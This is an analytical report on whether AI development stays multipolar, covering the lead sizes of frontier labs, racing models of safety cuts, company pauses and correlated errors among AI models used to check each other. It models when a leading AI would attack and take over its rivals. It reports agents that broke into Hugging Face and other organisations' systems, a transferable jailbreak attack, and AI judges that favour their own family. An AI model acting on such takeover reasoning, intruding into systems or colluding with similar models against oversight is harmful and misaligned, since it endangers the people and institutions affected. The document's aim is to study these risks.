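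In computer security, whether defence takes longer than attack may depend on how much both sides spend. Suppose a program has a hundred unknown flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. The defender has only a 1% chance of having repaired the flaw that the attacker found. If the defender repairs 95 of the flaws first, an attacker who knows one at random has only a 5% chance of getting in. Attackers therefore tend to have the advantage when both sides invest little, and defenders may have it when both invest a lot. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think it fairly likely that defence takes longer than attack and that the lag will be longer than the attack time.

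### Would the leader dare to attack?

An AI that could win might still decide not to try. In a fuller version of the model, each AI compares the expected value of attacking with that of leaving its rival alone. If the leader values victory at 100, peaceful coexistence at 60 and a failed attack at 0, it will attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. If it values a failed attack at 50 instead, it will attack when it thinks its chance is above 20%. Trade sanctions or retaliation can therefore prevent an attack by making failure worse for the leader. Without a substantial penalty for failure, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a leader that knows it is first to attack in almost all cases.

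A leader that isn't sure it is first has two reasons to defend itself rather than attack. A hidden rival may already be further along, which would make the leader's attack less likely to succeed. The rival may also attack first, and an AI without a defence would lose everything. Secrecy about progress might therefore make an attack less likely, although it also hides dangerous projects from inspectors.

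Having more rivals also favours defence. The leader has to divide its resources among several attacks, and it must satisfy AT < LT + DT for every rival. If it had an independent 80% chance of defeating each of five rivals, it would have only a 33% chance of defeating all five. The chances might not be independent, because rivals that use the same software could share a weakness. But rivals can also form an alliance. Together they may be stronger than the leader even if each is weaker alone, and they have more reason to cooperate as the leader grows.

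### How large are the leads today?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than fifty tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Between then and June 2026, 17 other models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days. Some models overtook the previous leader by less than the margin of error, so a stricter count would give somewhat longer leads.

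A company can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini held first place for 96 days, and then o1 held it for another 98, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. A Google model ended that lead in March 2025. The length of a company's lead is a better measure of whether one developer could pull ahead than the length of a single model's lead.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a one-point lead equals a little under four weeks of progress. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 put it about seven weeks ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 164. However, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) found that Fable 5.1 was three points ahead on software engineering, which may matter more for building the next AI.

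By November 2026 the newest models were almost level. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a separate index by the testing company Artificial Analysis (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). GPT-6.2 Astra then took second place, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The blogger Zvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable's lead disappears one step below its most expensive setting, where both models score 62. The two were also level on Epoch's index. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 61, Zvi reports. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of tests, which covers chip design, finance and nine other fields.

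The gaps behind these leading companies are wider. Epoch AI found that every model that has led its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are also behind. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best ones able to run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the gap on its index between the best model and the best open-weight model had grown from 3 points to 12. It had just replaced several of the index's tests, so the open-weight models did not necessarily fall that much further behind. Most of the index now consists of private questions, which developers cannot train their models on, so the old index may have made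 open-weight models look better than they were.

### Does AI already speed up AI research?

A lead of weeks would become more dangerous if AI had begun to shorten the time between generations of models. Direct measurements of this are scarce and hard to interpret, partly because a task that AI does faster is only one part of research. If AI took over 80% of the work and did it instantly, research would be only five times as fast, because people would still take as long as before to do the other 20%. If AI took over 99%, research could be a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration could therefore come late, when AI takes over the last few tasks that people still do.

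Current models still leave plenty for people to do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's research about AI calls for some of the same judgement as training models.

Two tests of "research taste", the ability to tell which experiments or ideas are promising, gave conflicting results. GPT-6.2 Astra set a record on TasteVal, although Zvi warns that the test has serious problems and that some of its answers may have leaked. On Anthropic's test of taste in safety research, newer models do worse than older ones once the testers remove a shortcut, and Zvi notes that some do worse than chance. The models may have poor judgement, or they may only disagree with the people who wrote the answers.

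Researchers' own impressions are not a reliable measure of how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a reason to be careful with any company's estimate of how much AI helps its staff.

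The best scores on Epoch's index have risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024. If AI had already made AI research many times faster, one might expect them to rise more and more steeply, so this is weak evidence against a large acceleration so far. It is weak because AI's help may only have made up for the problems getting harder, and because a point on the index is not a fixed amount of capability.

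### Why a short lead does not settle the matter

Today's short leads are evidence against a takeover by one developer in the near future, but much weaker evidence about what will happen once AI can do most AI research, because capability may then double much faster. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, even a seven-week lead could be enough for the leader to take over, if an attack took less than seven weeks plus the time needed for a defence.

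The public figures also compare only released models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. A developer that had started to improve its AI very quickly might have good reason to keep its best version private, and the public figures would then understate its lead.

The lead could also shrink in other ways. Staff change jobs and take ideas with them, and competitors can train their own models on a better model's answers. A spy who stole the leader's trained model could eliminate a seven-month lag almost immediately. A developer that wanted to keep its lead would have to prevent all of this while running a large organisation and, probably, selling its AI to millions of customers.

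We think a single developer is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage while the leader is only weeks ahead and each generation takes months to train. We would change that judgement if one developer began to produce new generations in days and the others could not copy its method.

### Seizure by a state

A government could put one actor in control without any technical breakthrough. It could nationalise the AI companies on its territory, or leave them in private hands and tell them what to build. The United States has done similar things. It took over the railways in December 1917 and ran them until 1920. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a public commission ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it. But such actions have legal limits. When President Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

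A government could also turn a small lead into a large one by seizing laboratories. If the United States put all its leading laboratories under one command, their nearest rival would be a Chinese developer instead of another American company a few weeks behind. Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average. The gain might be smaller in practice, since some researchers would resign and the laboratories would need time to combine their work. Companies could also merge voluntarily, but they would face many of the same problems.

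Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) describes a congressional commission's November 2024 proposal that the United States try to reach superintelligence first, through a programme modelled on the project that built the atomic bomb. The government could pay private companies to do the work without nationalising them. Other countries might still see the programme as an attempt to dominate them.

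### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that states would not let a rival win such a race. A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would have every reason to stop it. It could start with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Since every state knows this, none should expect a bid for monopoly to succeed. The paper calls this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

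In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, sabotage makes the leader's takeoff longer than its rival's, so takeoff time no longer cancels out. In the first numerical example, where the leader had an average margin of 57 days, saboteurs would have to delay it by about two months to give its rival an even chance. If the rival made no progress of its own, they would have to keep delaying the leader. The computer worm Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

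Experts at RAND, an American policy research institute, replied that the theory relies on "optimistic assumptions", Semafor reports. Cloud computing lets a project spread its work over many places, so there may be no single site to destroy. This objection is weaker for the largest training runs, which still need huge data centres that satellites can see, but stronger after training, when a developer can copy the finished model to many sites.

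RAND's other objection is that governments would find it hard to tell how far their rivals had got. This was hard even with nuclear weapons, and progress in software is easier to hide than a reactor. In 1949 the CIA thought that mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A government that underestimated a rival's progress in AI would act too late to prevent a monopoly, and one that overestimated it might bomb a data centre that was training an ordinary commercial model.

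## Does competition between developers make AI less safe?

The leading AI companies are often only weeks apart, so a developer that spends two extra months on testing may fall behind. This creates the risk of a race in which each developer gains by spending less on safety than its rivals. They might all prefer that everyone took more care, but none wants to be the only one to slow down.

### A model of the race

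*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this problem with a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

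Each team values the possible outcomes as follows:

- 1 if its own AI succeeds
- 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it.

The letter e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can come from fear rather than spite. In Murgia's Financial Times commentary *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, a former Anthropic researcher explaining why the companies keep racing mentioned "Fear that the next guy will do it even worse".

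Suppose two teams, with µ = 1 and e = 1, both start with a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, because its AI has an 80% chance of success, and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains 0.008. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its risk of disaster rises by 0.01, so it loses 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, the team cuts its precautions, and its rival does the same. They stop at a level of 0.5, where the gain and loss from a further cut of 0.01 would both be 0.005.

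This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected pay-off is 0.25. If both had kept to full safety, it would have been 0.5.

With n teams, the safety level at which they stop is s = µ/(en), or full safety if the formula gives 1 or more. The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is high, the teams usually differ so much in skill that dropping precautions rarely changes who wins. In the example, raising µ from 1 to 2 makes both teams choose full safety.

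### More knowledge can mean more risk

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know more. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take more risks than strong ones. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the result depends on the gap, ∆, between the best team and the second best. The best team always wins, and it chooses s = ∆/e, again up to 1. If it were any more cautious, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it.

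The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, teams are safest when they know neither their own skill nor anyone else's. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so do two teams that learn they are almost level. Whether it is safer for teams to know about each other (open information) or only about themselves (private information) depends on the parameter values. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, open information is safer, but the order reverses as skill becomes more important. This is because the winner under private information is reckless only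 if every team is weak, which soon becomes very unlikely, whereas under open information the top two teams only have to be close in skill.

More teams usually mean more danger, but they can also mean less. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and µ is 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to come first out of five than out of two.

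### What depends on the assumptions

In all three versions of the model, risk rises with enmity and falls as skill becomes more important. The percentages are a poor guide to real companies, because nobody can measure µ or e.

Some of the assumptions probably make the race look more dangerous than it is. One is that the first team to finish takes everything, but in today's market the second and third companies earn billions. Another is that precautions always slow a team down, but some make the product better. In 2022, for example, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The assumptions also leave out small accidents that could teach teams to be careful, and governments and customers that could punish them.

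Other assumptions in the model make competition look too safe. Only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, but a company in fourth place could also release something dangerous. The teams in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking, while a real developer may persuade itself that its AI is safer than it is, particularly if it has a deadline.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines the assumption that the prize is all-or-nothing. In its model, states compete to introduce a dangerous military technology that may cause a disaster for all of them. The paper finds that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance brings a larger increase in the chance of victory. If a lead of a few weeks in AI would bring only a few weeks of higher sales, developers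 have less reason to take risks than if it could bring permanent dominance. But a company that wrongly expects the winner to take everything will behave as if the race were decisive.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors also qualify the earlier result on information. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. Public test scores might therefore increase the pressure among the leading American companies, which are close together, and reduce it between American and Chinese developers, which are further apart. In November 2026 OpenAI published its progress in perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to help establish a shared yardstick. Those figures could make a common rule easier to write, but competitors can also use them to see how close they are.

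A laggard in a technology race does not always cut corners on safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe (2022) find that when states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Early use is a greater danger between bitter enemies. In a related model, *The IAEA Solution*, a leader can sometimes prevent a race by sharing other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous one. In both models, hostility and the size of the gap between leader and laggard matter more than the number of competitors.

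### A dropped pledge and several pauses

Anthropic provides the clearest example of competition weakening a safety commitment. In February 2026, it removed a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy to halt or withhold models if it could not guarantee proper safety measures in advance. Murgia writes that the company cited pressure from competitors and a lack of faith in promises that only one company makes. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

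The old policy had affected at least one decision. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing out their own models and Anthropic was completing a large funding round, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the team to take the time it needed. After nearly a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, and the company released it slightly late. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Amodei called the decision painful because of the market pressure.

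A company may achieve little by refusing a customer alone, because the customer can turn to a competitor. In a dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, Anthropic objected to military uses of AI such as autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance, and the Trump administration cut ties with it. According to Murgia, OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon within hours, and Google followed. OpenAI claimed to have negotiated its own safeguards.

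Yet companies also held back in 2026 without a law forcing them to. In August, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", as OpenAI later put it. It also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

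On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. No particular incident caused the delay of at least six weeks; Anthropic wants to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. It is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and it is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

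### How much did the restraint cost?

Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training begins. The post still accepts that the schedule changed, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

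A six-week delay is short compared with the speed-up that AI itself may be providing. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks out of twelve and still make as much progress as it did in twelve weeks the year before.

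Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which makes it hard to argue that the market punishes every company that slows down. The rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that same day, which forced some funds to buy.

The companies' later positions in the race are better evidence, and they show that a few weeks or months of caution did not ruin either company. OpenAI paused in September and cancelled a release, but by November its newest model was almost level with Anthropic's. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei wrote that this probably gave up much of a lead of several months, but the company was still at or near the front in the autumn.

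These cases rule out the strongest version of the safety race, in which competition forces every developer to take every shortcut. They fit a milder version quite well. In the racing model with open information, the leader takes precautions up to the amount its lead allows. OpenAI was ahead on one index when it paused in September, and Anthropic was ahead on another when it announced its delay. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is close to the usual lead at the top. The model also fits Anthropic's revised policy, which, according to Semafor, makes a pause depend on having a significant lead.

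A long pause by a company with no lead over its competitors would be better evidence against the model. The nearest example is Anthropic's delay in releasing the first Claude. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held Claude back for about six months because it wasn't sure Claude was safe. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT and became the most famous AI company in the world. Anthropic recovered, but it had far fewer competitors then, and far less money was at stake.

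No company has promised to keep slowing down if the others do not. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow its progress only together with the rest of the industry. He also reads it as warning investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. The one limit Anthropic has adopted on that process is that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this wholly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude might lead to a dangerous level of capability, over which the waiting periods would total only twelve weeks.

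Competition seems to allow precautions that take weeks, at least for companies near the front. But nothing that happened in 2026 suggests that a company would delay a very powerful AI by two years on its own, even if making it safe took that long.

### When competition rewards safety

Competition also gives developers reasons to be careful. A bank whose AI assistant leaks account details can switch suppliers, which it could not do if there were only one. Rivals have an interest in finding each other's mistakes. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Journalists and customers can also compare companies' records, and a poor record is easier to notice when a competitor has a better one.

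Amodei calls competition that spreads responsible practices a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes recruitment as the main mechanism. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic also published its work on constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles, and other developers could then use the idea. Volvo similarly let its competitors use its three-point seat belt, introduced in 1959, without paying for the patent.

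Amodei admits a tension in this strategy. A company has more power to pull others towards better practices when it is in the lead, but taking the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and that the safety gains are not worth it if even the best current practice is far from good enough. He also suspects that some job applicants praise a practice to improve their chances of being hired, which would mislead other companies about its importance.

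Competition for staff and customers rewards safety measures that those people can see. It does much less to encourage precautions inside the laboratory, such as testing a model before employees begin to use it. It also doesn't guarantee that a company's lobbying will match its reputation, since few customers follow lobbying closely enough to punish a company for it. Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised Amodei's essay but said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would have done none of the sensible things the essay describes.

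### Harm to people who are not customers

The case for competition is strongest when the person an AI might harm is also the one paying for it. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the developer loses the customer. But when models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during security tests in 2026, the victims had not chosen those models, so they could not have protected themselves by switching to another developer. A customer could also be satisfied with an AI that harms somebody else.

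The same difference exists in car safety. Buyers will pay for airbags that protect their own families, but they have less reason to pay for a softer bonnet that protects pedestrians. The European Union began to require pedestrian protection in 2005.

In the racing model, a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If most of the harm instead fell on outsiders, each team might still value its own situation after a disaster at 0.5. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, a µ of 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, this change raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 50%. Each team also values a rival's success at 0.5, so it now regards that outcome as no better than a disaster and behaves as it would with an enmity of 1. Developers who can pass the harm on to others will take more risks even if their enmity towards each other is no greater.

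Courts can make a developer pay for some of the damage its AI causes, but only up to what the developer owns. If a company worth $1 trillion has an AI with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is at most $1 billion. Spending $5 billion to remove the risk would therefore be a bad investment for the company, even though it would be well worth it for the world. Amodei himself rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety and also wants regulation.

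An accident at one AI developer can also harm its rivals. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each developer therefore has a reason to want the others to be careful. But a reckless company bears only part of the damage it causes, and careful companies may suffer for its accident too.

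## Would AI systems from different developers differ enough to check one another?

AI systems could do much of the work of finding faults in rival developers' systems. One company's model can review code written by another company's model, or watch the other company's agents for signs of misconduct. If the world had only one AI, people, simpler programs or copies of that AI would have to check it. Naam's wider case for having many AIs would be weaker if ten thousand AIs all had the same blind spots, so it matters how differently the systems fail.

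### What a second checker adds

Suppose two models inspect the same software and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, the second model finds 90% of what the first missed, and only 1% of the faults get past both. If the second model instead misses half of what the first missed, 5% get past both. That is half as many as one model would miss alone, but five times as many as with independent misses.

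Researchers often describe this overlap as a correlation between errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. In the example it is (0.05 − 0.01)/(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.44. A standard formula estimates how many independent checkers a group of n is worth, if ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.44, two checkers provide as much information as 1.4 independent ones, and ten provide as much as about 2. Adding more checkers cannot raise this above 1/0.44, or about 2.3. The formula does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

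### How often models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the first, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, against 33% at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

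Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across companies using a different measure, which subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

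Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, a second judge with errors this correlated would catch only about 40% of the first one's mistakes, while an equally accurate independent judge would catch 92%. On a dataset about safe and unsafe answers, a majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge alone.

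Two other studies, *Wavering Oracles* (2026) and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), apply the same formula to other tasks:

| Group of models | Task | Average error correlation | Worth in independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five small open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better answer | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three frontier judges (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
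| Seven models (*Wavering Oracles*) | Answering questions | 0.29 | 2.6 |
| Thirty answers from different small models (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | Rough numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.65 |

An average over pairs of models can still hide the most dangerous case, in which every model fails at once. If one model reporting a fault is enough to stop a release, a fault gets through only when every model misses it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, whereas the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3%. That 5.2% is just 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would count against every model at once, so the exact ratio between the observed and predicted rates is uncertain.

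Models' errors seem to overlap even more when they forecast real events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. The choice of questions affects the correlation, because a surprising election result, for example, makes nearly everyone's forecast wrong in the same direction. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions.

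### Hard questions or similar models?

Two models could make the same mistakes without being unusually similar, because some questions are hard for everyone and some wrong answers are tempting. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of data Kim and Goel used, with a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each question. Most of the extra agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

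This does not prove that the models are independent. Researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it simply look hard. Jo and his co-authors demonstrated the problem with OpenAI's models, which appeared nearly independent of each other when analysed alone. The correlation emerged only after they added models from other developers. Hossain's team partly avoided the problem by measuring difficulty with a separate group of weaker models. On one of their two datasets the correlation between frontier models did not change, and on the other it fell only from 0.42 to 0.38.

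When models miss the same fault, the reason matters for deciding what to do next. A developer with unusual methods could help if the models missed it because they resemble each other, but if the fault is simply hard to find, a more capable checker would be more useful than a more unusual one. The reason makes little difference to someone who relies on the checkers today, because the fault gets through either way.

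### The same ideas in different words

A checker also has to think of what might go wrong, so it matters whether different models come up with different ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. A program scored how similar the answers were in meaning, from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. Answers from different models had average scores between 0.71 and 0.82, and many of the metaphors about time, for example, compared it to a river.

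Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will look fairly similar. They collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas and found that 20–32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity, a level the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's answers passed that level two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests, and people have also been calling time a river for thousands of years. Schaeffer's team also found that the models gave more varied answers when prompted for variety, so users may be able to correct part of the sameness.

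### Why models resemble each other

Frontier developers train on much of the same text, including web pages, Wikipedia, books and public code. Nearly all use some version of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. They also use similar methods to turn a trained network into an assistant, and staff take these methods with them when they change jobs.

The text that models share in their first stage of training may matter more than the later training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) taught a small model the format of a metaphor without showing it any metaphors about time, and it still favored comparing time to a river. When they added an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model kept writing about rivers. It learned the sandwich comparison only when the example appeared about five to seven times. They conclude that the later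 stage reveals and strengthens preferences from the first. If this holds more widely, a developer who wanted an independent model might have to change the text it first learned from, which is far more expensive than changing the later training.

Developers also train models on the outputs of other models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Such copying can pass on weaknesses as well as skills. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of odd characters that would make Vicuna, an open-weight model, answer harmful requests, then tried them on commercial models. The strings worked on GPT-3.5 in up to 88% of cases and on GPT-4 in 54%, but on Claude 2 in only 2%. Vicuna had learned from conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain why OpenAI's models had the same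 weakness.

### Where the models differ

Political and cultural differences between models are easier to find. Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models from several countries to describe thousands of political figures and then to rate how favourable each description was (*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, 2024). Western and Chinese models differed in which figures they rated favourably, and so did Western models from different companies. The same model's ratings could also change with the language of the question. Chinese law requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Comparing its answers with those of a model from another country would reveal that omission.

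Within one country the range may be narrower. In 2024 David Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models, and most scored left of centre, regardless of developer. In November 2025 Anthropic tested whether models treated requests from opposing political sides equally well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. A Claude model graded the answers, although Anthropic also tried other graders.

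Developers publish different rules of conduct too. OpenAI's Model Spec sets a chain of command in which the company's rules outrank a business customer's instructions, which outrank a user's. Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions, and tells Claude to refuse even Anthropic if the company asks for something clearly unethical. For a time in 2025, xAI's published instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Such differences could help one model question another's decision about whom to obey, but they would do little to stop both from overlooking the same programming error.

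Disagreement between models is also a poor sign of useful independence if one model is simply worse. In *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026), models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek judged 100 test cases, and all three agreed on only 55. Anthropic's model matched the majority of ten human judges on 99 cases, Alibaba's on 79 and DeepSeek's on 58, so most of the disagreement came from mistakes by the Alibaba and DeepSeek models.

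Weaker models can still be useful as part of a group. The six frontier judges that Hossain's team tested were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open-weight models raised this to 3.8. But the larger group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while the three best judges alone reached 93.3%. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) trained a program to combine 15 models' answers and found that it tended to give more weight to models with unusual errors than to individually accurate ones. Someone choosing a second checker should therefore consider which faults it finds that the first one misses, as well as its overall score.

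### Judges that favour their own kind

A model may also be too lenient with answers that resemble its own. Goel and his co-authors had nine models mark free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. One judge, a large Qwen model from Alibaba, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other families, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

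*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family bias in AI judges from four open-weight model families. Each family's judge favoured its own family by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. Changing the judges on the panel altered 18.5% of the results. More than half of the verdicts also reversed when the two answers swapped places.

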